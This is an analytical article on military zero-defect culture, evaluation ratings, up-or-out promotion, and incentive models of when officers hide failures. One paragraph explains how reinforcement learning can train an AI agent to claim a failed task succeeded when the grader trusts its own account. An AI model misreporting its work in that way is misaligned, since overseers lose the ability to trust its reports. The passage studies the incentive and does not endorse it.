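# Zero-Defect Culture in Militaries and the Punishment of Reported Failure

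## What is a zero-defect culture?

A zero-defect culture is a working climate in which people treat any mistake, or any admission of one, as disqualifying. The phrase was first used in American missile factories in the 1960s, as the name of a goal. By 1970 Army officers were using it as a criticism, and in 2025 the Pentagon was still announcing reforms to counter this kind of culture.

The problem arises more often in routine administration than in battle. Suppose a captain commands a company of 120 soldiers, all of whom must finish a yearly training course by Friday, and by Friday only 103 have finished. The form for battalion headquarters has a single box for a percentage. The captain can write 86, or write 100 and put the other 17 through the course next week, when nobody is likely to check. Many officers face a similar choice because, as Wong and Gerras note in *Lying to Ourselves, Part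 One*, a study for the US Army War College, the Army readily passes requirements down to units whether or not the units can meet them all.

Writing 100 would be concealment, which means leaving a known failure out of a report, softening it, or presenting it as success. Whether the captain does it depends partly on the command climate, which is what the members of a unit believe their commander rewards, tolerates and punishes. If a colonel has forgiven a dozen bad figures but his captains have heard only about the one he did not forgive, they will act on that one. The colonel also contributes to each captain's evaluation report, the periodic written rating that promotion boards read, and under competitive promotion rules a lukewarm rating can do lasting harm.

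Careerism, which means putting one's own advancement ahead of the duties of the post, is a related complaint. Bacevich, then an Army captain, wrote in *Progressivism, Professionalism, and Reform* that most officers deplore the careerist's "inordinate personal ambition" but that the officer corps tolerates it. Careerism is a fault in a person, while a zero-defect culture is a fault in the person's surroundings, so either can exist without the other. An ambitious officer may hide failures even from a forgiving commander, and an officer with no ambition may hide them from an unforgiving one just to keep the job.

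### From factory goal to complaint

*An Analysis of Zero Defects Programs and Employee Motivation* (Miller, 1970) traces the first Zero Defects programme to 1962, at the Martin Company's plant in Orlando, Florida, which was building missiles for the US Army. Lockheed Martin, the company's successor, explains in *Zero Defects* (2018) that aircraft makers in the Second World War had let minor defects through for mechanics to fix later, but a multi-stage rocket does not return for repair. Philip Crosby, the quality manager on the Pershing missile, therefore set the standard at no defects and focused on preventing errors instead of catching them at inspection. Lockheed Martin credits his standards with cutting the missile's rejection rate by 25 percent and scrap costs by 30 percent, though these are its own figures.

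The Department of Defense's *A Guide to Zero Defects* (1965) will surprise anyone who knows the phrase only as an insult. Officials insisted that the programme was voluntary and was not a technique for evaluating employees or censuring error. They told managers to set attainable goals, such as halving a defect rate, and to put only group results on public charts, because a chart of one worker's poor performance could provoke a bad reaction.

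They also described a procedure called Error-Cause-Removal. A worker who kept making a mistake wrote on a form what he thought was causing it. His supervisor investigated, and management either fixed the cause or explained why it could not. One sheet-metal worker reported that he was making defective parts because his machine stood too close to a wall for him to handle large sheets. The supervisor confirmed this and found that the cramped space was also dangerous. The plant sent the large sheets to other machines until it could move the wall. According to the Department of Defense, most of the causes workers identified this way lay in tools, facilities and procedures, which management controlled.

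So the original programme depended on people reporting what had gone wrong. It also rested on the officials' stated assumption that the typical employee does not try to cover up his mistakes. That may have been reasonable for a machinist whose scrap rate would never go before a promotion board. Some critics called the programme a gimmick, but even its supporters were not asking for perfect people. Miller described its purpose as reducing fallibility.

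By 1970 Army officers were using "zero defects" as an accusation. That spring the Army's chief of staff ordered a study of professional standards in the officer corps. The US Army War College completed it in about ten weeks, using questionnaires from 415 officers and seminars with about 250 of them. In the resulting *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970), one captain complains of an "overemphasis on zero defects" and asks commanders to use mistakes to teach people, not destroy them. Another describes the fear that a subordinate who admits his unit is less than perfect will lose his post and receive a bad evaluation report. The War College acknowledged that its sample leaned towards successful officers at Army schools, so these comments establish that the complaint existed, but not how many officers shared it.

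The War College recommended, among other things, that the Army publicly recognise that "zero defects" does not apply to every aspect of management. That wording suggests how the term's meaning reversed. The 1965 manual had offered the programme to all personnel at every level of the defence effort, but a target of zero defects is much less suitable for a lieutenant learning to run a platoon than for a soldered joint.

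### The 1995 survey and Perry's remarks

The complaint became widespread again in the 1990s. The Army had cut 450,000 active and reserve members since 1989, and fewer posts meant stiffer competition for promotion. In 1995 its research institute assessed command climate across the force using responses from more than 24,000 soldiers and civilians.

The line people remember from that survey is almost certainly one respondent's comment rather than a finding about 24,000 people. It reached the public through the Pentagon's press service, in *Perry Says Military Needs Bold, Daring Leaders* (Kozaryn, 1996), which reported that, according to the survey, telling the truth in a zero-defects command ends a career faster than blundering or getting caught in wrongdoing does. The Army's chief of staff had printed the original sentence some months earlier in a list of excerpts in *Leadership for the 21st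 Century* (Reimer, 1996). The words directly after it are "I have seen many good officers slide into ethical compromise," and the first person indicates that the passage is an individual's comment. Neither source gives a figure for how many other respondents agreed.

The full survey might settle that, but the Army did not release it. According to the Deseret News article *Army is riddled with doubts about leadership*, the Army refused the Associated Press's request to see the study, though it was not classified, and supplied a brief summary instead. Many respondents saw distrust within the officer corps and a blind ambition for promotion, yet most admired their leaders and were satisfied with Army life. Lieutenant General Theodore Stroup, the Army's deputy for personnel, told the Associated Press that the service's system of ethics was "not broken". He had been gloomier in an article of his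 own, writing that something had happened to the Army and that it was time to face it. The famous sentence is therefore good evidence of what at least one respondent believed and of what the Army's top general thought serious enough to publish, but not of how common the belief was.

In August 1996, Kozaryn reported on an interview with William Perry, the Secretary of Defense. A few weeks earlier, Perry and two generals had answered questions in the Senate about the terrorist attack on Khobar Towers in Saudi Arabia. One of them, General J. H. Binford Peay of US Central Command, had told the senators that demanding zero defects produces timid leaders and eventually leads to lost battles and higher casualties. In the interview, Perry said he wanted commanders with some daring and objected to "stomping on a person" each time daring led to a mistake. He gave the example of military aviation, saying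 that aircraft crashed nearly every week, the services studied every crash, and the accident rate had dropped remarkably over the previous ten to twenty years.

The example is of limited help because nobody can hide a plane crash, while headquarters will never hear of the captain's 17 untrained soldiers unless the captain mentions them. Perry addressed that problem more closely later in the interview, when he said that commanders who lack the means for a mission have a responsibility to tell their superiors. He said that if such a request reached him and he could not supply the means, he would change the mission. Promising to treat someone who brings bad news this way is different from tolerating bold mistakes.

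### Beyond the US Army

British officers have made the complaint too, though the article most often cited to show this is weak evidence. Lieutenant Colonel Eccles of the Royal Tank Regiment served in Sarajevo in the mid-1990s at the headquarters of IFOR, the NATO-led force in Bosnia, and wrote about the Americans there for *The British Army Review*. *Risk Aversion and the Zero Defects Culture* described an intolerance of mistakes that pushed decisions so far up the chain of command that battalion commanders personally approved each soldier's leave pass. According to Chuck Spinney, an American defence critic who recirculated the article in 1998, Eccles blamed political correctness and the fear of casualties, of making mistakes and of appearing to disagree with a superior.

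Eccles meant all this as a warning to his own side, and he remarked in passing that his readers had seen "shades or elements" of the same thing in their own organisations. *If you take no risk, you will suffer no defeats*, an essay on the defence website Wavell Room, complains more directly that fear of failure, and of what failure does to careers, has made the British Army slavish about risk procedures. It argues that commanders will risk their lives but not their careers. Both pieces are opinion, and both are about caution. An officer who never takes a risk may have nothing to conceal, so timidity and false reporting need separate evidence.

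### Punishing a failure and punishing its report

Kozaryn explained "zero defects" as several rules: make no mistakes, do not question decisions, and never deliver bad news. Treating these as one rule hides differences that matter a good deal to a captain with 103 trained soldiers out of 120.

A battalion commander who marks down every captain whose company falls short, however he learns of it, is punishing the failure. A captain who admits a shortfall is treated the same as one whose shortfall an inspector finds. Another commander is untroubled when an inspector finds a shortfall but furious with the captain who writes 86, because that figure now goes to brigade under the commander's own name. He is punishing the report, which is what Reimer had in mind when he condemned a philosophy by which "it is worse to report a mistake than it is to make one." Other commanders do nothing to the captain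 who writes 86 but save their praise and best ratings for captains who write 100. They are not rewarding the report, though they may sincerely believe that they run tolerant battalions.

These policies can be hard to tell apart in practice, whatever the commander intends. If headquarters has no inspectors and learns of shortfalls only from the captains, a rule against failure punishes only the captains who admit to it, even if the commander meant to punish poor training. Similarly, where captains compete for a limited number of top ratings, going unrewarded is itself a loss.

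High standards are compatible with tolerating error, because a standard sets what the work must achieve, while intolerance of error concerns what happens to the person when the work falls short. Martin's programme aimed for zero defects, and the Pentagon's version asked workers to report the causes of their defects on forms. Reimer wanted to stamp out the zero-defects mentality, but he also wanted tough, realistic training. When he led Forces Command, three divisions fell below the second-highest readiness level. He wrote that he took no pride in that, but that he was proud of a system in which their commanders could report it.

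Some errors still call for punishment. An officer who orders live firing without clearing the range, or who skips a safety check to get home early, has made a mistake that coaching won't correct, and the next one may kill somebody. Removing such an officer protects the soldiers, and the prospect of removal makes others more careful. Confession can't excuse every offence, because a negligent officer could then escape punishment by confessing promptly. Reimer offered the benefit of the doubt to subordinates who were "honestly trying", which excludes the reckless and the idle.

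Deceit is the other exception. The War College recommended that the Army both expect mistakes in training and take immediate disciplinary action against officers who violated ethical standards. The pairing is sensible, but it can discourage officers from correcting false reports. A captain who falsely reported 100 last month cannot correct the figure now without admitting the lie, so the penalty that might have deterred it is now a reason to continue it.

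### Why the question arises for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, such as repairing a piece of software. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, and a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, gives the attempt a score, called the reward. Training then makes behaviour that scored well more likely and behaviour that scored badly less likely. If the repair fails, the model can report that it failed or claim that it worked. If the grader checks only whether the software runs, both statements get the same score, and training doesn't favour the true one. If the grader relies on the model's own account, the false claim scores higher, and training makes false claims more common. The difference in score is enough to cause this, even if the model has no ambition or fear of a bad rating.

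## How can one bad mark end an officer's career?

One bad mark can end an officer's career without anybody deciding that it should. The US Army limits how many top ratings each commander may give, promotes a set number of officers from a mostly good field, and discharges many who miss promotion twice. Each rule has a sensible purpose, but together they can make a small difference between two officers' files decisive.

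### Who rates the captain

Two people write the evaluation report for the captain with 103 trained soldiers out of 120. Under the U.S. Army's *Evaluation Reporting System* (2025), the regulation that governs these reports, the rater is his immediate supervisor, normally the battalion commander, who must have supervised him for at least 90 days. The senior rater is the rater's supervisor, normally the brigade commander, who must have been the captain's senior rater for at least 60 days. The Army was still using the same family of forms in May 2026, according to its *Army Fitness Test (AFT) Entry Guidance on Evaluation Reports* (2026).

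The rater judges how the captain performed and ticks one of four boxes, from "excels" down to "unsatisfactory". The senior rater judges his potential on a separate scale, whose top box is "most qualified". Both add written comments. For most captains, the senior rater is also the final reviewer, so the person who checks the report for fairness has written part of it. Chaplains, lawyers and medical officers may also have an intermediate rater, and a uniformed Army adviser reviews the report if nobody in the rating chain is a uniformed Army official. A captain can comment on a seriously unfavourable report before it goes to headquarters, and he can also appeal.

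Neither the rater nor the senior rater can give everyone the top mark. The rater must keep "excels" below 50 percent of his reports on officers of each grade, and the senior rater must do the same with the top box, "most qualified". For colonels, the top box must stay below 24 percent, and the top two together below 50. The count carries over when a commander changes jobs. Suppose a brigade commander has rated nine captains and given four of them the top box. If he gives it to a tenth, that makes five out of ten, which is not below 50 percent. In what the Army calls a misfire, headquarters will change the tenth captain's rating to "highly qualified" but still count it as a top box in the commander's total.

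In 2013, when the National Guard published an article on the coming forms, only senior raters had a running count of this kind. Army officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that the rater's cap controls inflation. But GAO's *Military Officer Performance* (2024) found that the cap may also lead a rater to give a strong officer an average mark, to save top marks for officers he has not met yet. One Army officer told the auditors that raters may withhold top marks from people close to retirement, who no longer need them. A second-best box may therefore reflect the captain's place in the queue for top marks more than his work.

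### Why faint praise does damage

The cap applies only to the boxes, not the written comments. GAO interviewed 19 officers from across the services who had sat on promotion boards, and 16 knew of phrases that raters use as signals, such as "promote immediately" and "future general". They said that boards take vague wording, or the absence of such phrases, to mean that the rater would not endorse the officer. They had not been trained to read reports this way but had learned to during their own careers.

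Rating inflation occurs when raters increase their praise until nearly all officers' reports look alike. If 95 out of 100 reports rate an officer "outstanding", a promotion board learns almost nothing from the word, and the five reports that describe a solid year's work stand out. A rater who admires a captain can therefore harm his career by calling his work "solid" and meaning it as praise.

Inflation also keeps criticism out of written reports. One officer complained to GAO that the reports give only positive accounts, with little on what needs to improve. Another received critical feedback in a conversation at the end of his rating period, so no board would see it, and he said it had let him improve without harm to his career.

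The boxes work differently, because the cap guarantees that second-best marks are common. If a random half of the captains got top boxes each year, only about one in 64 would get six in a row. In practice top boxes probably cluster on favoured officers, but even if the same people got them every time, about half of all files would contain a lower mark. A board can hardly disqualify officers for a mark that so many of their competitors share. The dangerous marks are those few competitors have, such as a reprimand, a removal from command, or one lukewarm paragraph among several glowing ones.

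The Marine Corps deals with inflation another way. Its raters score up to 14 attributes on a seven-point scale, and the service calculates each rater's average across all their reports on officers of the same grade. Readers can then recognise a 4 from a rater who averages 3.5 as praise. Raters can mark as they like, but an officer who falls below a lenient rater's average may still look weak.

### What the board sees, and for how long

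A promotion board is a panel of officers who compare files, usually of people they do not know. They read evaluation reports, awards, education records and any letter the candidate has sent. *HRC addresses Board File preparation in Facebook outreach to field* (Ruderman, 2017) reports that members can see every evaluation, according to an officer from the Army's selection-board office. The officer was correcting many soldiers' belief that boards saw only the last three or five. Every later board can therefore see a bad mark from early in a career.

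Promotion boards also see adverse information, meaning recorded findings of misconduct or failure. Until 2021, Army boards saw only the performance part of an officer's file. According to Stars and Stripes' *Army officers to face more scrutiny as promotion boards gain access* (2021), boards for major and above then gained access to restricted records as well, including reprimands, nonjudicial punishments, removals from command and summaries of substantiated investigations. The Army notifies the officer, who may send the board a reply. According to the U.S. Army's own account of the change, boards do not see minor traffic offences or most conduct more than ten years old. In the same account, the general in charge of personnel management was confident that officers would still have room to develop. In 2025 the Pentagon set out to loosen the rules on adverse information.

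Promotion board members have little time to read each file. The boards that considered lieutenant colonels for promotion to colonel in 2026 convened on 6 April and were due to recess on about 10 April, according to an Army message reprinted by Army National Guard AGR Jobs (2026). If a member had 600 files to read, an invented figure, and worked eight hours on each of those five days, he would have four minutes per file. Members may not read every file themselves, since one told GAO that colleagues had presented summaries of some. Of the 19 members GAO interviewed, 17 said they had enough time. This is somewhat reassuring, but a member may feel he had enough time because a reprimand or a missing phrase let him decide quickly.

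### Up or out

The military generally cannot hire a major from outside, so it has to promote captains. Captains who stayed indefinitely would keep the lieutenants below them from being promoted, so the up-or-out system makes officers leave if they fail to advance. The Heritage Foundation's *Restoring Military Professionalism* describes the original aim as a young officer corps that could expand quickly in a war, in which a successful career meant a wide variety of assignments.

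An officer below colonel who comes up for promotion on schedule and is not chosen has, in legal terms, "failed of selection". A captain or major who fails a second time generally has to leave the service under section 632 of the U.S. Code, *Effect of failure of selection for promotion*. The officer can propose a departure date no later than the first day of the seventh month after the month in which the results come out.

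RAND's *Failure of Selection for Promotion* describes several exceptions. An officer who already qualifies for retirement retires, one within two years of qualifying stays until he does, and the Army may choose to keep others at their present rank. Congress has also created an alternative system for certain designated specialties, which counts failures differently under section 649f. An ordinary captain, however, can lose his chance at the traditional military pension, because it requires twenty years of service and he usually comes up for major after about ten.

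Short command tours make each evaluation report matter more. If a captain commands his company for 18 months, he may get only one or two reports for the job that boards care about most. A bad first quarter takes up a large share of that record, and he may hand over the company before his improvements show. Another captain told the US Army War College in 1970 that officers held back honest readiness reports because they and their raters held their posts so briefly that they feared "even one poor report" would count against them.

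### An invented board with 100 files

In an invented example, a promotion board has 100 captains' files and 70 places for new majors. Eighty files have no blemish, and the other 20 have one each, such as a poor inspection or a lukewarm report.

Suppose first that a strict board ranks every clean file above every blemished one. It fills its 70 places from the 80 captains with clean files, so none of the 20 blemished captains is promoted. One mark is enough to fail a captain even though the board promotes 70 percent of the field. This can happen even if the members consider the marks minor, as long as they prefer a clean file when two captains look otherwise alike.

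A lenient board might decide that five of the blemished captains did good enough work elsewhere to rank between 51st and 70th. It would rank the other 15 last. The results depend heavily on how many places there are to fill.

| Places | Strict board: clean files promoted | Strict board: blemished files promoted | Lenient board: clean files promoted | Lenient board: blemished files promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
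| 90 | 80 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| 70 | 70 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 65 of 80 | 5 of 20 |
| 50 | 50 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 50 of 80 | 0 of 20 |

The two boards promote the same numbers when there are 90 places and when there are 50. Leniency helps a blemished captain only when the number of places falls between those two. A drawdown, in which the services shrink and posts disappear, can therefore produce zero-defect results even when the board has not become less forgiving.

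A drawdown also changes what counts as a blemish. With 50 places, either board must turn away 30 captains whose files are clean, and it may have to choose them by a second-best rating or a dull sentence from six years ago. A commentator in RallyPoint's *Army's paradox* described this during an earlier round of cuts, when older reports and previously masked records came back into consideration as "discriminating factors".

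Senior officers face this pressure now. *Pentagon chief set to announce additional cuts in senior officer positions* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) reported in September that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, was about to announce a 20 percent cut in posts for generals and admirals. A week earlier, he had announced a new Joint Warfighter Evaluation for colonels and Navy captains seeking promotion (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon adds new 'warfighter' evaluation for officers seeking first star*). The evaluation might give promotion boards a better basis for choosing than an old blemish, but it might equally give them another place to find one.

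A board also cannot give a captain credit for reporting a failure himself if his file does not mention that he did.

### What officers told the War College

The 1970 study that recorded the early complaints about zero defects also examined how this kind of competition affected officers. The US Army War College sent teams of one faculty member and one student to lead discussions at Army schools. A panel of student judges sorted the written answers into themes. The researchers analysed the questionnaires, discussions and background interviews separately before combining them, so that one source would not influence the others.

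Officers repeatedly described ambitious commanders on short tours who had barely mastered the job, were too busy to listen to their subordinates, and were determined to send their superiors optimistic reports. One captain said that a battalion commander pursued his mission with the utmost proficiency, and that "His mission was getting promoted!" Another wrote that too many officers would "go to any means" to get a high rating. A colonel said that reports "are shaded" and hide the true state of an organisation.

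The War College concluded that inaccurate reporting was "rampant throughout the Army", and said that officers of every grade it had sampled, from first lieutenant to brigadier general, perceived it. It said reported accomplishments differed from real ones in areas including aircraft readiness, body counts and rates of absence without leave. It decided that the Army had caused most of the problems itself, in large part through its system of rewards, and that Vietnam and changes in American society were less to blame.

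"Rampant" is a strong word for what the study could establish, because its evidence was officers' perceptions, often of other officers. It did not compare reports with the units they described. The researchers warned that complaints about superiors can be "convenient rationalizations for personal inadequacies". They also admitted that they could not separate cause from effect. Competition for promotion may have led officers to falsify statistics, or inexperienced commanders may have encouraged false figures by relying on statistics because they did not know their jobs. The researchers were impressed that officers of different ranks and branches told such similar stories. That makes it unlikely that a few bitter captains invented the problem, though officers who attend the same schools may also repeat the same secondhand stories.

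The more senior the officer, the fewer departures from the Army's ideals he perceived, a finding that bears directly on the boards. Senior officers may have had a wider view or heard only good news. The system had also promoted them, and the War College doubted that leaders who had excelled under the system's rules would start to change them unprompted.

### The complaint in 2001

The complaint continued after the draft, the Cold War and the cuts of the 1990s had ended. Bacevich linked careerism to a scandal over recruiting irregularities, and Wong and Gerras later found officers falsely reporting compliance.

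In 2001 General James L. Jones, the Commandant of the Marine Corps, called the zero-defect mentality a cancer. He told students at the Army's staff college that he "never would have made it past major" under the standards they faced. That same year General John M. Keane, the Army's vice chief of staff, wrote to senior commanders about why junior officers were leaving. He said captains were frustrated by a perceived zero-defect mentality and by leaders who took away their responsibility for fear that something would go wrong.

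Neither Jones nor Keane was a disgruntled captain, so nobody could dismiss their complaint as an excuse for a stalled career. But Jones was talking about how severely the services judged officers, while Keane was talking about commanders who would not delegate. Keane was also passing on what captains believed. Neither statement is evidence that officers were hiding failures.

### The Navy's reliefs of commanders

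In the Navy, the complaint is mainly about relief, the removal of an officer from command. *Mission Command and Zero Error Tolerance Cannot Coexist*, an article published by the US Naval Institute, argues that intolerance of error was one of the main reasons officers were relieved over the previous two decades. According to the article, three admirals of the Second World War would probably not reach even captain today. Chester Nimitz received a reprimand after grounding a destroyer, the Secretary of the Navy reprimanded Raymond Spruance, and Ernest King had negative fitness reports.

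The Navy's evaluation system resembles the Army's. According to GAO, superiors score most Navy officers on seven traits, rank them against others of the same grade, and make a promotion recommendation, with limits on how many can receive the two highest recommendations. A relief stands out in such a record much as a reprimand does in an Army file.

The three admirals show that an officer with one serious mark can still have great ability, so a blemish does not prove an officer unfit. But they are a selective sample, because they are famous for succeeding after the Navy forgave them. Articles of this kind leave out officers who were forgiven and then lost a second ship. To show that the modern Navy is too severe, one would need to know how many reliefs followed honest errors and how many followed drunkenness, abuse or fraud.

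### In defence of the boards

RAND describes promotion as choosing the best qualified from "a group of generally outstanding officers". If there are 100 good candidates and 70 places, the board must reject 30 of them whatever method it uses. If it ignored blemishes, it would have to choose by some other small difference, such as a rater's prose style, which may be an even worse predictor of who will command well.

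A blemish can be useful evidence even when most officers who have one are fit for promotion. Suppose that four of the invented board's 20 captains with blemished files would fail badly as majors, as would six of the 80 with clean files. The failure rate is 20 percent in the first group and 7.5 percent in the second. A board that knows nothing else is right to prefer clean files because it will promote fewer bad majors, but it will also turn away 16 blemished captains who would have done well.

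Both sides can accept those figures. Defenders of the boards care most about the soldiers who would serve under the four, while critics care most about the 16 and what younger officers learn from watching them go. The type of mark also matters, because a conviction for fraud is far stronger evidence than a poor inspection in a captain's second month. A board with a few minutes per file may not weigh them differently. Defenders also assume that officers with clean files have failed less often. If some of those officers were just better at hiding their failures, the gap between 20 percent and 7.5 percent narrows.

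It is hard to establish how officers with a bad mark fare. A proper test would compare the promotion rates of officers whose files differ in only one kind of mark. GAO instead asked a small group of volunteers how they used the reports, and it warned against generalising from their answers. It also found that the Army had last completed an evaluation of its rating system in 2014 and had no plan for regular ones. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation that the Army assess the effects of the cap on top ratings. The claim that one bad mark ends careers is therefore based on the rules, arithmetic like that above, and what officers say.

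Officers also have little information about why they miss promotion. Ruderman reported that the Army's personnel command does not release rankings that would show soldiers how they compared with their peers. Under the hypothetical strict board, ten captains with clean files also miss promotion. A captain who misses it with one poor inspection on file will probably blame the inspection, and so will the lieutenants who worked for him.

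## When does hiding a failure pay?

If a captain can lose a promotion over one poor inspection, he has a reason to hide a failure, but he risks someone finding out. In a RAND report for the Pentagon's research agency, Stockfisch argued that defence information could not improve until officials recognised how its quality depends on the incentives to produce it. A small model with invented numbers makes those incentives easier to see.

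### The basic calculation

Suppose a failure has already occurred and the captain knows about it. Reporting it costs him R. If he hides it, somebody discovers it with probability q, and discovery costs him D, which includes the penalty for the failure as well as the penalty for hiding it. Both costs measure how much worse off he is than if nobody had ever learned of the failure. A purely self-interested captain hides it when

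q × D < R

Let R be 10, D be 40 and q be 0.2. His expected loss is then 8 if he hides the failure and 10 if he reports it, so he hides it, even though discovery would hurt him four times as much as reporting. The table starts from this case and makes one change at a time.

| Change | Cost of reporting (R) | Average cost of hiding (q × D) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | Hide |
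| Harsher penalty for hiding | 10 | 0.2 × 60 = 12 | Report |
| Better inspection | 10 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | Report |
| Milder response to reports | 7 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | Report |
| Harsher punishment of failure itself | 20 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | Hide |

A harsher penalty for hiding works once D passes 50. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, similarly concluded that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors when companies risk lawsuits for withholding bad news. But a harsher penalty also gives a captain who has already lied more reason to keep quiet. Lighter punishment for those who come forward willingly gives that captain a reason to confess, and *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997), a study of how to pay people for early warnings, notes that honour codes often promise it.

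Better inspection works once q passes 0.25, but it requires inspectors and takes up the time of the units they visit. Levitt and Snyder point out that monitoring is cheap and easy for a bank teller but much less feasible for research and development. An inspector can count a captain's trained soldiers much as an auditor counts a teller's cash, but would find it much harder to check the captain's opinion that his company is ready to fight.

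A milder response to reports leads captains to report once R falls below 8, and it weakens deterrence by less than the full cut in R. A captain who plans to hide any failure already expects to lose only 8 by failing. If R drops from 10 to 7, he reports and loses 7, so his expected loss from failing falls by 1, not 3. Levitt and Snyder cite a related result by Kaplow and Shavell, who showed that the right mix of penalties for reported and detected violations can induce firms to report their own harmful acts.

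R can also be a lost reward. The calculation is the same if a captain loses praise worth 10 for being honest, or a trained model loses part of its score. A commander who punishes the report more than the failure creates a worse problem, because R can then exceed D. If the penalty is 10 for confessing and 8 for being discovered, the captain does better by hiding the failure even when discovery is certain, and no amount of inspection will help.

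### Why harsher punishment of failure can backfire

In the starting case, D consists of 10 for the failure and 30 for hiding it. In the last row of the table, the commander adds 10 to the punishment for failure. A captain who confesses receives the whole increase, while a captain who hides the failure receives it only if somebody finds out. R therefore rises by 10, but the average punishment for hiding rises by only 2. Hiding now lowers the captain's average punishment by 10, up from 2 in the starting case.

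The commander could raise the penalty for hiding as well, but can do no more than end the captain's career. If the end of a career counts as 40, and admitting a failure already carries a penalty of 40, the commander cannot punish the lie any further. The captain then does better by hiding the failure whenever there is any chance of escaping discovery. This is the extreme case of a zero-defect culture, and it can arise even if the commander detests dishonesty.

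Commanders punish failure to reduce it, and they may succeed. Suppose the penalty for failure is 7, hiding a failure adds 30 if it is discovered, and inspectors discover one hidden failure in five. The average penalty for hiding is then 7.4, slightly more than the 7 for reporting, so captains report. Out of 100 captains, 20 fail and all 20 report it. The commander then raises the penalty for failure to 20. Captains take more care and only 12 fail, but the penalty for reporting is now 20 and the average penalty for hiding is 10, so all 12 hide it. Inspectors discover two or three. The commander sees recorded failures fall from 20 to two or three, and he may well conclude that the harsher penalty worked.

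He has prevented eight failures but no longer hears about nine or ten others. Whether that is an improvement depends on what he could have done with the information. If the failures are untrained soldiers, he could have trained them before they deployed. If nobody can fix the failures afterwards, 12 hidden ones may be better than 20 reported ones. Either way, the higher penalty deters less than he thinks. The penalty on paper rose from 7 to 20, but what a captain expects to lose by failing rose only from 7 to 10, because the captain can always hide the failure.

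### Short tours

An officer who will soon leave his post may escape the consequences of hiding a failure. Suppose inspectors have a 2 percent chance each month of finding a hidden failure, and nobody traces it to a captain who has left the company. With R at 10 and D at 40, he reports a failure only if the chance of discovery before he leaves is at least 25 percent, which takes a little over 14 months to accumulate. On an 18-month tour, he therefore reports failures from roughly the first four months and hides any that happen later. On a three-year tour, he reports those from roughly the first 22 months.

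The Army's own risk does not fall when the captain leaves, because the failure is still there. It may come to light under his successor, who will have to explain it.

Frequent handovers can also make failures easier to report, though. Levitt and Snyder argue that auditors and outside consultants can deliver bad news freely because they did not cause it, and that a consultant loses this freedom once he has helped to change the organisation. A new company commander is in a similar position. In his first week he can report that 17 soldiers are untrained and lose almost nothing, but after six months he is responsible for the shortfall. Short tours therefore do the least damage where someone makes a thorough count at each handover.

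### Five levels of command

A captain's report still has to get past his superiors. If each of five levels passes on 80 percent of the bad news it receives, the share that reaches the top is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. If 30 companies out of 100 have failed, the general hears about roughly ten of them, even though every officer in the chain passes on most of the bad news he gets. Even if each level passed on 95 percent, only about 77 percent would reach the top.

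The loss accumulates because each officer faces a choice like the captain's. A colonel who forwards a captain's report of a shortfall is reporting a failure in his own battalion, so he has an R too.

Information also gets lost when nobody is hiding anything. The Nautilus Institute, citing Downs, notes that a message is significantly distorted when it passes through many officials who each condense it a little. Suppose a battalion has five companies of 120 soldiers, four of them fully trained and one with 103 trained soldiers. The captain of the fifth company reports 86 percent, the battalion correctly reports 97 percent, and brigade headquarters reasonably writes that training is on track.

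The 80 percent figure may fall as levels are added. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, examined nearly 10,000 assessments of employees' ideas at a consumer goods company and found that managers in steeper hierarchies sent fewer ideas up for company-wide consideration. Economists had predicted that a middle manager with more superiors would pass on more, because they could catch his mistakes. In a follow-up laboratory experiment, people passed on far less when they believed their efforts gave them little control over the outcome, while fear of negative feedback seemed to play a minor role.

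Those managers were judging other people's suggestions and had no failures of their own to confess, so fear may matter more to a captain. But the experiment suggests that some silence comes from thinking a report is pointless. The model can include this. If reporting brings the captain help worth 3, his net loss from it falls from 10 to 7, and he reports. If he expects his superiors to do nothing, the loss stays at 10. Perry offered this kind of help when he promised to change the mission if a commander lacked the means to carry it out.

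### Paying for early warnings

Levitt and Snyder asked how an employer should pay employees for reporting bad news when she also wants them to work hard. In their model, an employee chooses how hard to work, which his employer cannot see. He then learns privately how likely his project is to succeed and reports this to her, truthfully or not. She may then cancel the project.

If the employer never does anything that affects the project's result, she doesn't have to pay extra for honesty. She can base the employee's pay on the result, regardless of what he told her, so he has no reason to lie. She can still use his warning, for instance by licensing another firm's technology as a backup while the project continues. Levitt and Snyder conclude that bad news is not inherently hard to communicate.

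Cancelling the project changes this, because nobody will know whether it would have succeeded, and its success was the only evidence of how hard the employee had worked. The employer must now pay more for a warning than for a failure that came without one, but less than for success.

An invented example shows how their formulas work. A lazy employee gets a project whose chance of success is drawn at random between 0 and 1. A hard-working employee gets the better of two such draws, which raises the average chance of success from one half to two thirds, but he needs 10 in extra pay to make up for the extra work. If the employer never cancels a project, she can pay nothing for failure and 60 for success, because working hard then raises his expected pay by one sixth of 60, which is exactly 10. She pays 40 on average.

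Now suppose she wants to cancel every project with less than a 30 percent chance of success. She must pay about 77 for success, 23 for a warning that leads to cancellation, and still nothing for an unannounced failure. An employee whose project has a 20 percent chance can expect about 15 if he keeps quiet, so he gives the warning and takes the 23. One with a 50 percent chance can expect about 38, so he carries on. Her average wage bill rises to about 52. Lazy employees draw hopeless projects more often and can now collect 23 for reporting them, so she must pay more for success to keep people working.

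The employee faces the captain's calculation with different numbers. He loses 54 (77 minus 23) if he gives a warning, and 77 if the project fails without one. At a 30 percent chance of success, his expected loss from staying silent is 0.7 times 77, or about 54, so he is indifferent. Levitt and Snyder's employer always finds out when a project she allowed to continue has failed, but the captain's colonel may never find out, which makes silence more attractive to the captain.

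Levitt and Snyder also advise the employer to promise to let some projects continue even though she expects to lose money on them, because each cancellation weakens the link between effort and reward. If she cannot keep that promise, she may do better not to seek warnings at all. An officer who takes over a subordinate's job at the first hint of trouble creates a similar problem, since nobody can tell afterwards whether the subordinate would have managed. General Keane's captains complained of leaders who took away their responsibilities this way.

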